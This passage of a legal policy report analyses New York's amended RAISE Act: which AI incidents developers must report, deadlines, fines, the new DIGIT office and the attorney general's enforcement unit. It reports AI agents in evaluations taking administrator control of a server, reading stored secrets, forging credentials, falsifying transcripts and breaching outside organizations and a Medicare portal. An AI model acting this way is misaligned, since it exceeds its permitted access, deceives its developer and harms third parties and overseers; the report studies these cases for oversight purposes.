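| Agents in an evaluation were using an internal server to communicate and reach other parts of the network | 27 June | 30 June | 21 days after |
| Agents had taken administrator control of that server | 5 July | 8 July | 13 days after |
| A new alert pointed to unusual activity, which responders linked to ExploitGym | 19 July | 22 July | 1 day before |
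| Evidence connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 23 July | 2 days before |

If the reporting period began on 19 or 20 July, OpenAI announced the attack before the deadline, although a public announcement is not a report to the attorney general and the homeland security division. The discovery on 5 July matters most. By then responders had found an unauthorized account and other signs that the agents had administrator control of the server. A critical control had clearly failed, and there was a good argument that the risk of critical harm had increased. A report would have been due on the evening of 8 July UTC, more than two days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

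The state might not have been able to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and could truthfully have reported that it had fixed the problem. But New York officials would have known that a developer's agents had seized control of part of its network, which the public did not learn until after the attack.

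OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communications at the time. Under the June 2025 bill, lawyers could have argued over whether a junior responder's findings started the reporting period. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers those signals.

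If the amended law's deception category did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI had reason to suspect deception. The forged credentials were discovered in the investigation that began on 19 July, which suggests a deadline of about 22 or 23 July. If only the falsified transcripts counted, the reporting period might not have started until METR's team began work, after arriving on the evening of 29 July. The deadline would then have fallen in August, when the attack was already widely known.

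Arnold and Llerena doubt that such cases need a fast deadline. They suggest that a company could send a short notice immediately and a fuller report after dealing with the incident. That would have suited 20 July, when OpenAI was still shutting systems down, better than 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face had begun.

### The Anthropic and Medicare cases

The table applies both sets of categories to the three cases. It has a separate row for the evidence of increased risk that the June 2025 bill required.

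| Version and category | Hugging Face | Anthropic's models | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: known critical harm | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| June: autonomous behaviour no user requested | Met | Depends on the instructions | Probably met |
| June: theft or escape of weights | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| June: critical failure of controls | Met | Probably met | Arguable |
| June: unauthorized use of a model | Missing | Missing | Missing |
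| June: evidence of increased risk | Probably met | Arguable | Weak |
| Amended: access to weights, with injury | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Amended: harm from a catastrophic risk | Missing, unless a small harm is enough | Missing | Missing |
| Amended: loss of control, with injury | Injury missing | Injury missing | Injury missing |
| Amended: deception of the developer | Arguable, probably fails on risk | Not shown | Not shown |

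For Anthropic, much depends on what the models were told to do. If a mistake in the test setup directed a model to a real organization instead of a simulated one, and the model attacked it as instructed, the behaviour was arguably requested. The fault would then be a failure of Anthropic's controls, and a critical one, since three organizations were breached. If the models went looking for real targets, as Engadget's wording suggests, the behaviour was also autonomous. Either way, Anthropic could have argued that a mistake in configuring a test is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. The state could have answered that malicious software running on 15 systems directly demonstrates what the model can do outside a test.

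The deception category would probably not apply to the Anthropic case. A malicious software package may deceive the people who install it, but the amended law counts only deception of the developer. If the environment was misconfigured, the models may not have had a barrier to get around.

It isn't clear from the public accounts when Anthropic discovered the breaches, so the deadline is uncertain. Its announcement on 30 July would have fallen within 72 hours only if Anthropic had learned of them on 27 July or later. The evaluations went back to April.

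The Medicare case would have been hard to classify as reportable under either version. An agent that enters a government health portal without permission is probably acting on its own, but access to one portal is weak evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The evidence would have been stronger if, for instance, the agent could have changed treatment records. The amended law's loss-of-control category requires bodily injury, so a breach of medical privacy would not qualify.

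If the incident had been reportable, though, OpenAI would have missed the deadline. Even if it had learned of the access on 31 August, the 72 hours would have ended on 3 September, a week before it told the Australian government. That notice would not have satisfied New York's law, because foreign governments do not receive reports under either version.

### Stolen weights with no injury

Neither version clearly required a report in all three real cases, but they would treat a theft completely differently. Suppose at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that a departing employee has copied the weights of its best model and is offering them for sale. The developer's tests have shown that the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon once its safeguards are removed. Two weeks later, the police arrest the employee and recover what they believe is the only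 copy.

The June 2025 bill would have required a report by 10:00 on Thursday 4 March, while the weights were still for sale. The offer to sell a model with that ability would have been strong evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill might not have covered the theft of a model no more capable than those anyone can download for free.

Under the amended law, the developer would not have to report the theft. Nobody was hurt, so the weights category does not apply. The employee deceived the developer, but the model did not, so the deception category does not apply either. Even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, the theft is not a catastrophic risk, because that requires specified conduct by a model and a person committed the theft.

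In the July attack, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. If they had used that access to copy a model's weights to an outside server, the June 2025 bill would almost certainly have required a report within three days. Under the amended law, OpenAI would have had to report the copying only if someone was injured or if the agents' deception met the category's test for increased risk.

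## What can New York do to a developer that does not report?

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the June 2025 bill. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the amended law sets no fine for them. DIGIT can charge a penalty of $1,000 a day for failures to do with registration and fees, but not for a missing incident report.

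### From a share of computing costs to a fixed sum

The first version of the bill, from March 2025, would have let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 5% of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for any later one. The New York State Senate still publishes this text. The developer would have reported the compute cost itself, in a yearly filing that accompanied its audit report.

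By 9 June the sponsors had replaced the percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. None of them seems to have explained the change in public, but it fits their other cuts. They had also removed the audit and the yearly filing of compute costs, so the state would no longer have had a figure from which to calculate a percentage.

The fixed and percentage limits are equal at a compute cost of $200 million, where 5% is $10 million and 15% is $30 million. Only companies that had spent more than $100 million could count as large developers, so the fixed limits were harsher only for those that had spent between $100 million and $200 million. Companies that had spent more than that faced lower maximum penalties in June than in March. Each table cell gives the maximum for a first violation and then for a later one.

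| Total compute cost of frontier models | March 2025 text | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million, $15 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| $200 million | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million, $150 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| $5 billion | $250 million, $750 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |

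The law firm Morrison Foerster said the last reduction, from $10 million and $30 million, brought New York closer to SB 53. Under the March formula, only a company with $20 million in compute costs would have had a limit as low as $1 million for a first violation, and the March text did not cover companies that small.

Under the March text, a company that punished an employee for reporting a risk could also have owed that employee up to $10,000 per violation. If a group of companies had arranged its structure to avoid liability, a court would have had to ignore the structure and make the affiliated companies pay together. Neither provision survived into the June 2025 bill or the amended law. The amended law counts affiliates' revenue in determining whether a developer is large, but no clause makes a parent company pay its subsidiary's fine.

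### What section 1427 punishes

Section 1427 of the amended law, in the New York State Senate's printed text, lets the attorney general seek a fine where a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that section 1421(4) prohibits;
- fails to report an incident "as required by" section 1422;
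- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the published plan for managing catastrophic risk.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. The June 2025 bill also based the penalty on severity. Neither text specifies whether severity means the seriousness of the incident or of the failure to report it. A company that reported a fatal accident one hour late could owe a great deal if severity refers to the accident, but would owe very little if it refers to the delay.

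The amended law also does not state whether a late report counts as no report. The words "as required by" suggest that it does, because a report on the fifth day misses the 72-hour deadline. A developer could argue that the words only identify which incidents it must report, but that argument is weak because it would let a company report a year late without penalty. The Legislature could have settled the point by adding "on time".

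The penalty for breaking the 24-hour rule on imminent danger is less certain. Section 1422 requires a developer to "report" a critical safety incident to DIGIT but to "disclose" an imminent risk to the police or another suitable authority, and section 1427 penalizes only a failure to "report". The attorney general would argue that both duties are in section 1422 and that an ordinary reader would call both of them reporting. But if a court decided that the two words meant different things, a developer that told DIGIT on the third day and never told the police or another suitable authority would have broken the law without risking a fine under it.

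False reports raise a similar difficulty. The June 2025 bill's ban on false statements covered incident reports. The amended law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a company gave DIGIT a false incident date to hide a missed deadline, that might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that a report with a false date is not a "compliant document", or that the company had still not reported as required.

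### Counting violations

A developer that misses one report could violate section 1427 more than once. It has failed to report an incident. If a report counts as a document, the developer has also failed to transmit one. If it promised prompt reports in its framework, it has probably broken the framework too. A court might well refuse to punish one omission three times, but if it accepted all three as separate violations and treated the second and third as subsequent to the first, the maximum penalty would be $7 million.

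Several missed reports are a simpler case, but the total penalty is still uncertain. Suppose a developer hides five incidents over a year and the attorney general sues over all of them at once. The table shows the maximum penalty under three readings of the law. It includes the June 2025 bill because that bill also used the words "first" and "subsequent".

| How a court counts five unreported incidents | Amended law | June 2025 bill |
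|---|---|---|
| One continuing violation | $1 million | $10 million |
| Five first violations, because no court had yet found the company in breach | $5 million | $50 million |
| One first violation and four subsequent ones | $13 million | $130 million |

The law makes each day of delay a new violation for registration, but not for incident reporting. A developer that is already a week late in reporting an incident therefore risks little more in fines by waiting a month, unless a court treats the longer delay as more severe.

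### Smaller developers

Under section 1427, the attorney general cannot bring civil actions against smaller frontier developers, because every ground for those actions begins with "a large frontier developer". EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) correctly points out this limit.

The threshold is based on revenue, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with well over 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing in its first year. If it then lost control of the model and someone was injured, section 1427 would not let the attorney general fine it for not reporting the incident. Under the June 2025 bill, the same laboratory would have been a large developer and could have been fined $10 million.

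The Legislature could have set a lower maximum fine for smaller developers instead of leaving them out, and section 1427 already scales fines to severity. Supporters of the revenue line can say that a young company should not risk closure over paperwork, and a $1 million fine would be heavy for a business with no sales. Section 1429 lets DIGIT write rules to carry out the act, but it doesn't mention fines, so DIGIT probably cannot extend them to smaller developers by regulation.

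The attorney general may have another way to act. Under section 1424, the act does not limit remedies under existing law, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* points to the office's broad civil authority over violations of law. The best-known source of that authority is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business's repeated or persistent illegal conduct. A startup that hid a series of incidents would be an obvious target. A single missed report would be a harder case, and the company would argue that the Legislature had deliberately chosen not to punish it.

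### Court orders and private lawsuits

Under the June 2025 bill, the attorney general could also ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief". An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a declaration is a ruling on what the law requires. The attorney general could therefore have asked a judge to make a company file its report, repair a failed control or withdraw a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Section 1427 of the amended law has no such clause and allows only a civil action "to recover a civil penalty".

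For incident reporting, an injunction might have been more useful to the state than the fine. If a company pays $1 million instead of describing an accident, the state still lacks the information. The attorney general could ask for an order under section 63(12), but would have to show repeated or persistent illegality, which the June 2025 bill did not require.

Neither version lets private people sue over a violation of the act. Someone hurt by a stolen model cannot claim damages for the developer's failure to report the theft to the state. They can still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence in guarding the model, because section 1424 does not affect those rights.

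### DIGIT's $1,000 a day

DIGIT can impose a separate penalty itself, without going to court, after giving notice and holding a hearing. Section 1428 applies this penalty to a developer that operates in New York without a current disclosure statement, submits false information in the statement or fails to pay its share of the office's costs on time. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or the false information remains uncorrected, plus "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That phrase could mean the unpaid bill itself or an extra sum of the same size.

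At $1,000 a day, a company would owe $365,000 after a year and would take about two years and nine months to reach $1 million. The daily penalty is in addition to any other penalty under the act, and the attorney general could argue that an unfiled statement is also a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. According to The Paypers, the state says it may take action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

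The penalty provision also contains a drafting error, since it applies to a person who develops or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines. Because the rest of section 1428 concerns large frontier developers, a court would almost certainly read the penalty as applying to them.

DIGIT cannot use this penalty against a company that has registered properly but hidden an incident. Section 1428 also does not let DIGIT cancel a registration as punishment, so a developer that hides an incident can keep operating in New York while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

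### The attorney general's ASSET unit

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the act. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead the office's work on the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it. The unit will be part of that division and work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to the local news report *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

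James has not said how many people the unit will have, and it was still hiring lawyers in late November. It appears to be the first state enforcement team set up to work only on AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

The unit is responsible for much more than frontier models, including data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. It will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to other investigators in the office. Consumer fraud produces a steady supply of complaints, whereas only a handful of companies must report frontier-model incidents, and they may go months without one. The RAISE Act could easily become a small part of the unit's work.

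The unit will also have to find out that a report is missing, which is difficult because a company that doesn't report an incident leaves no record of it with DIGIT. News coverage, a victim or another regulator might reveal the incident, but if it happened inside the company, the most likely source is an employee. In September 2026, James's office asked people who work in the AI industry to send it information about dangerous or illegal conduct, and it offers a confidential portal for this. Mondaq expects more complaints as a result. The alert partly makes up for the employee protections that the sponsors removed in June 2025, but it does not protect employees from being fired.

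The unit can use other laws too. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security and notice of data breaches, so an AI incident that exposed New Yorkers' personal data could bring a separate duty to notify. The office has also said it will use the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The FAIR Business Practices Act, a recent state law, may help where an AI agent damages another company. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that the act lets the attorney general, but not private plaintiffs, sue over unfair or abusive conduct, and that it protects businesses and non-profits as well as consumers. These laws mostly punish the harm or the poor security behind it, while only the RAISE Act punishes a developer for failing to tell DIGIT.

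Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) advises companies to strengthen their incident procedures and check that their public claims about AI match their documented practices. The second recommendation fits section 1427, which allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own published framework, even if nobody is hurt.

### Would a company pay the fine instead of reporting?

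The fines are tiny relative to revenue. Every large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of that revenue and a $3 million fine less than 0.6%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than $400 billion in revenue in its audited accounts for 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds. Private AI companies often publish only unaudited estimates of their revenue, but no plausible correction to them would make $1 million a serious cost.

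The June 2025 fines would not have been ruinous either. A company with revenue of $400 billion a year takes in $10 million in about 13 minutes. Only the March formula would have raised the limit with the size of the business. A company that had spent $5 billion on computing would have faced a limit of $250 million, which it would have had to take seriously.

A fine also deters a developer only if it expects to be caught. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the state will learn of an incident, the expected fine for hiding it is at most $100,000 under the amended law and would have been at most $1 million under the June 2025 bill. Either amount could be less than the cost of an investigation that an honest report might start.

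Reputation probably matters more than the fine. DIGIT's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a company that reports on time can usually expect the details to stay out of the newspapers. A company caught hiding an incident faces a public lawsuit by the attorney general over a concealed injury, and its customers, investors and staff will read about it. But reputation, like the fine, only matters if the incident is discovered. It gives a company a strong reason to report an accident that outsiders will notice anyway, and much less reason to report one that only a few engineers know about.

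One reasonable argument for modest fines is that large penalties give officials too much discretion. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that the June 2025 bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A $30 million fine for breaking such a vague rule would have given the office great power over a company's decisions. The amended law removed that rule and defines an incident more specifically, so the objection now supports the narrower duties better than it supports the lower fines.

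The other argument is that heavy fines make companies less candid, because a report can reveal a different violation. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, someone is later injured, and the developer discovers while writing its report that it had ignored the security practices in its own framework. If it reports, it faces a fine of up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it faces that fine and another for the missing report, for a maximum total of $2 million to $4 million depending on how a court counts the violations. A company that compared only the maximum fines would report if it put the chance of discovery above 50% with a $2 million total, or above 25% with a $4 million total.

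Those percentages would be the same if every fine were ten times larger. The worry about candour is therefore a reason to fine companies much more for failing to report than for the fault a report would reveal, or to treat them leniently when they come forward, but it is a weak reason to cut every fine by 90%. The amended law sets the same maximum fine for both violations and does not guarantee leniency, although a court could consider a prompt report when weighing severity.

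The amended law's narrower definition of an incident also reduces the risk that high fines would lead developers to file many doubtful reports, so the Legislature could probably have kept the $10 million fine for failing to report.

In November 2026, Hochul announced a state research centre that will test AI systems and said she would look for more ways to strengthen New York's AI safety laws in the coming months, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. She did not commit to higher fines.

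## What is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and what happens to a report?

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is a new office within DFS that will administer the amended law. From 1 January 2027 it will register large frontier developers, charge them for its costs and receive incident reports from developers and the public. It must review every report from a developer, but it does not have to investigate, reply or warn the public. It may share reports with other agencies. From 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized totals.

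The New York State Senate's printed text defines the office in one sentence, as a part of DFS that reports to the superintendent (the head of the department) and implements Article 44-B. The text sets no qualifications for the office's director, no minimum staff and no budget. The governor nominates the superintendent, so the strength of the office will depend heavily on who is governor.

### Why a financial regulator

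Under the June 2025 bill, the attorney general and the homeland security division would have received incident reports. Under the amended law, DIGIT handles registration, reports and rules, and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine listed the planned office's tasks as making frontier models more transparent, monitoring compliance and writing rules. DFS already does similar work for banks and insurers, which probably explains the choice, although neither Hochul nor the sponsors seem to have given their reasons publicly.

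New York created DFS in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. DFS inspects the companies it supervises and charges them assessments to cover the cost. The DFS cybersecurity rule already requires these companies to notify the department of cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has years of practice in receiving short, incomplete reports from companies that are still working out what went wrong.

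The department has also urged banks and insurers to keep up with changing cyber threats, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. It gave the launch of powerful new AI models as an example of a change that could require them to update their risk assessments. The department also has recent experience building reporting systems. In March 2025 it launched DFS Connect, a portal for companies and consumers that will replace older, separate systems over three years, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

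But DIGIT will not have all the powers that DFS has over a bank. Banking law lets the department examine a bank's books and take away its licence. Article 44-B does not give DIGIT the right to visit a developer, read its internal records or question its engineers. The article's reporting rule is also weaker than the DFS cybersecurity rule. Banks and insurers must keep DFS informed as they learn more about a cyber incident, whereas a frontier developer "may" file an amended report.

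Staff who can judge whether a bank protects its passwords may also not be able to judge whether a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, a question that a report could raise. DIGIT will need people who understand how developers train and test models, and the companies it oversees are competing to hire them.

Moving the reports also has drawbacks. DFS does not coordinate emergency responses, as the homeland security division does, and the attorney general will depend on DIGIT to pass reports on. Still, one office that can write forms, answer questions and adopt rules is probably more useful than two agencies with no instructions about what to do with a report.

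### The path of a report

DIGIT will receive three kinds of confidential document, and the amended law treats each of them differently.

| | Incident report from a developer | Incident report from the public | Summary of internal-use risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Every frontier developer, when an incident occurs | Anyone who chooses to | Large frontier developers, normally every three months |
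| Must DIGIT review it? | Yes | No, but it may | The law does not specify |
| May DIGIT send it to other agencies? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the public obtain it through a records request? | No | No | Probably not |
| Does it count in the annual report? | Yes, in anonymized totals | Only if DIGIT reviewed it | Only if DIGIT considers it relevant |

Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model that runs equipment in a Buffalo warehouse, and a worker breaks an arm. The developer learns the facts at 10:00 on Tuesday 2 February 2027, so its report is due by 10:00 on Friday 5 February. The developer files the four required items through DIGIT's portal.

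DIGIT must then review the report. The amended law sets no deadline for the review and does not specify what it must involve, so reading the report once would arguably be enough. DIGIT could ask the developer for more information, but the developer has no express duty to answer unless DIGIT creates one by regulation.

The injured worker could also file a report, since DIGIT's web page invites the public to report suspected incidents, according to Infobae. The worker might not know which model was running the equipment or whether its training passed 10^26 operations. Many public reports will probably concern ordinary chatbot faults, so it makes sense that DIGIT can set them aside.

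DIGIT might also set aside a report that matters. If the developer decided not to report the injury, the worker's account might be the only evidence DIGIT received. An engineer's report on the public form might likewise be the only evidence of an incident that her employer has hidden. DIGIT could reduce this risk by always reading reports that name a registered developer or come from someone who works for one, which would not commit it to investigating them.

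DIGIT may then send the report to "other governmental entities". The amended law suggests that it consider the severity of the incident, any continuing danger, legal obligations, the need to coordinate with others and what information is available. In the warehouse case, it might send the report to an agency responsible for workplace safety. The phrase is not limited to New York, so DIGIT could also send a report to a federal agency or another state.

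The rule for the attorney general is slightly stronger, because DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports there, but it can still decide not to. This matters for late reports. If the developer filed on 9 February instead of 5 February, DIGIT would have the evidence of the delay, but only the attorney general could seek a fine for it. The two offices could solve this with a standing agreement that DIGIT forwards every late report, which the law allows but does not require.

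### Confidentiality

The amended law exempts incident reports submitted to DIGIT from New York's public-records law, including reports from the public, so a public-records request to DIGIT for the warehouse report will fail. The exemption still applies if DIGIT sends a report to another agency.

There are good reasons to keep a new report confidential. It might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired, or help an attacker find one. A company's lawyers will also let its engineers write more freely if competitors and journalists cannot read the report. But most of these reasons weaken with time, and the exemption has no end date, so the public will have no way to check whether DIGIT acted on a report from five years ago. The Legislature could have required DIGIT to publish a short account of each incident once the danger had passed.

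The exemption frees DIGIT from having to release a report on request, but it does not expressly forbid DIGIT from publishing a warning. If several hospitals were using a model that had injured a patient, DIGIT could presumably warn them or the public. The exemption also doesn't protect the developer's own copy of a report in court, so an injured person who sued the developer could still ask a judge to order the company to produce it.

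The exemption does not cover the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger, because that notice goes to the police or another authority, not to DIGIT. The records law does have its own exceptions for some police records.

The exemption for summaries of internal-use risks appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments submitted "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably reject that argument, because section 1422 also requires DIGIT to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries and to limit access to them. The Legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

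DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to keep reports on internal use from unauthorized people. The act has no equivalent clause for other incident reports, such as one about a customer's use of a released model, although the same care would be sensible.

### The annual report

DIGIT must produce its first annual report on 1 January 2028. The report must contain anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents DIGIT has reviewed, any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, relevant developments, and any changes it recommends to the act. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

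The warehouse injury would appear in that report almost eleven months after it happened, perhaps as one of four incidents. With so few companies involved, anonymity will be hard to preserve. If newspapers have covered the injury, readers will know which company it was. If they haven't, DIGIT might describe the incident so vaguely that other developers learn nothing useful.

The amended law names nine recipients for the annual report: the governor, the four leaders of the two legislative chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one technology committee in each chamber. The law does not require DIGIT to publish the report, but a member of the public could ask for it because the law does not exempt it from records requests.

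DIGIT's power to recommend changes may be its most useful one, because it will be the first state body to see how the definition of a critical safety incident works in practice in New York. If it received no incident reports in 2027 while newspapers described several serious incidents, it could say so in its own report. However, DIGIT is not independent of the superintendent and the governor, who could influence what it recommends.

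### Registration and the published list

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The statement is a registration rather than a licence, so DIGIT does not have to approve a model, and the developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.

The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts who can answer official questions, and its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who own 50% or more, and many have no such owner. A developer that goes public could therefore have much less to disclose.

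The required list includes nothing about the models themselves, so the developer does not have to name them or state how much computing it used to train them. DIGIT may require additional information, however, and a list of each company's frontier models would help it judge whether an incident is reportable.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. A private company that raises money often could have to renew several times a year, because a new investor buying 6% would probably count as a material change. The amended law does not set a deadline for renewing after such a change.

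DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have registered. Anyone will be able to see which large companies accept that the law applies to them, and people would ask why a company was missing. DIGIT must leave out only the contact details, so it could apparently also publish who owns each developer. The list will not include smaller frontier developers, and DIGIT may not know that such a company exists until the company files a report.

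Whether a company must register on 1 January 2027 depends on its revenue in 2026, a year that will have ended the night before, so a company near the $500 million threshold will have to estimate its revenue.

### Who pays for DIGIT

DFS will divide the cost of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the amended law does not specify how to calculate them. Suppose DIGIT's work costs $4 million a year and only two developers have registered, one with $400 billion in revenue and the other with $600 million. If they paid equally, each would owe $2 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would owe about $6,000 and the larger one would owe the rest.

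Charging the industry spares DIGIT from competing with schools and hospitals for money in the state budget, and spares taxpayers the cost of overseeing some of the world's richest companies. The law sets no limit on these costs, so in principle DIGIT could hire as many specialists as the work requires.

A regulator may become too close to the companies that fund it, especially when there are only a handful. The companies' influence is limited here because payment is compulsory, and a company that does not pay is barred from operating frontier models in New York and risks a penalty. The companies could still object to particular expenses, and a superintendent who wanted good relations with them might keep the office small.

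Hochul has also given DIGIT a wider role than the act does. *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, published by the New York Governor's Office in July 2026, described it as a central body for digital safety and technological governance that would "first focus" on large AI developers. The act lets DFS charge developers only for administering Article 44-B, so any later work on other issues, such as children's online safety, would need other funding.

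### Summaries of internal-use risks

Large frontier developers normally send DIGIT their summaries of internal-use risks every quarter, but a developer may propose another reasonable schedule in writing, which DIGIT can accept. On the DFS timetable, the first summaries should be due by 30 April 2027. National Law Review advises companies to confirm which period their first filing must cover.

The duty covers "any assessment" a developer has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it has nothing to summarize. Its published safety framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but the law does not set how often it must assess them. The amended law also does not require DIGIT to review the summaries, although collecting them would have little point otherwise.

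### The power to require more

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt regulations to implement the act and "consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are information from after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the transmission of safety frameworks to the office.

DIGIT could fill the most obvious gap in the reporting system with a rule requiring information that emerges after an incident. For example, it could require a second report after 30 days on the cause, the damage and the repairs. Such a rule would be easy to defend because the statute explicitly mentions this kind of information.

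It is less clear whether DIGIT could require developers to report stolen model weights before anyone is injured. The words "additional reporting" are broad enough, and early notice of a theft would help safety. But a developer would argue that Hochul and the Legislature had negotiated this point and settled on a narrower duty. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in 1987, when it struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after the Legislature failed to agree on any. A rule requiring developers to include thefts in their regular summaries might be easier to defend in court than one creating a new 72-hour duty.

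DIGIT's powers are more clearly limited when it comes to how companies design their models. When Hochul introduced DIGIT's first employee in September, she also raised the idea of an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a system down. Section 1429 covers reporting and publication, and no other section of the act requires developers to be able to shut down a model. A rule on kill switches would almost certainly need a new law.

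News reports on DIGIT's preparations do not mention any proposed regulations. Article 44-B, including section 1429, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and S8828 has no clause letting DIGIT adopt rules before then. New York also normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. Unless DIGIT uses an emergency procedure, developers will probably spend at least the first months of 2027 working from the statute and the department's guidance.

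### Preparations in 2026

In April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* referred only to a new office within DFS. By July, the governor's office was calling it DIGIT. The table lists the main steps since Hochul signed the amendment and the dates that follow.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment that creates the office |
| 21 September 2026 | Hochul announces DIGIT's first full-time employee |
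| 10 November 2026 | DIGIT opens its registration portal, and Hochul launches the research centre at Binghamton University |
| 17 November 2026 | The attorney general announces her own enforcement unit |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended law takes effect, and large frontier developers must have registered |
| 30 April 2027 | First quarterly summaries should be due |
| 1 January 2028 | First annual report |

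DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, its deputy director. He is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits an office whose first jobs are registration, forms and guidance, but his hiring leaves open who will assess technical evidence.

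Hochul announced his appointment almost six months after she signed the amendment and 102 days before it takes effect. Spangler's article does not name a director or give a budget or a staffing total. With one full-time employee in late September, DIGIT was starting late, even for an office that expects few reports, because it also has to register companies, calculate their fees and decide what rules it needs. DFS staff from other teams may have done some of this work, since the portal opened seven weeks later.

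The portal is for large frontier developers, and The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must use it. According to National Law Review, a company's representative has to set up access, confirm that they are authorized to act for the developer, and submit the disclosure statement. Companies are not legally required to register until 1 January.

DFS has also published guidance on amended incident reports, the registration date, the timetable for quarterly summaries and how the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines interact. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a regulation, but a company that disagreed with DFS about a deadline could follow its own reading of the statute and defend it if the attorney general sued.

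The federal government may be a larger source of uncertainty. In an email to Spangler, a White House official objected that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would damage American innovation. In a December 2025 order, President Trump had already announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul called his approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and her spokesperson said she would use every tool she had to protect New Yorkers.

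### The research centre at Binghamton University

DIGIT may get some of the technical help it needs from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The center will independently test advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers.

When Hochul first announced the centre in January 2026, its purpose was more academic. SUNY described a centre for basic technical research on AI safety, security and transparency. *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, from the New York Governor's Office, emphasized public-sector uses of AI. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million. The centre's role in reviewing developers' frameworks became prominent by November,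 after AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer.

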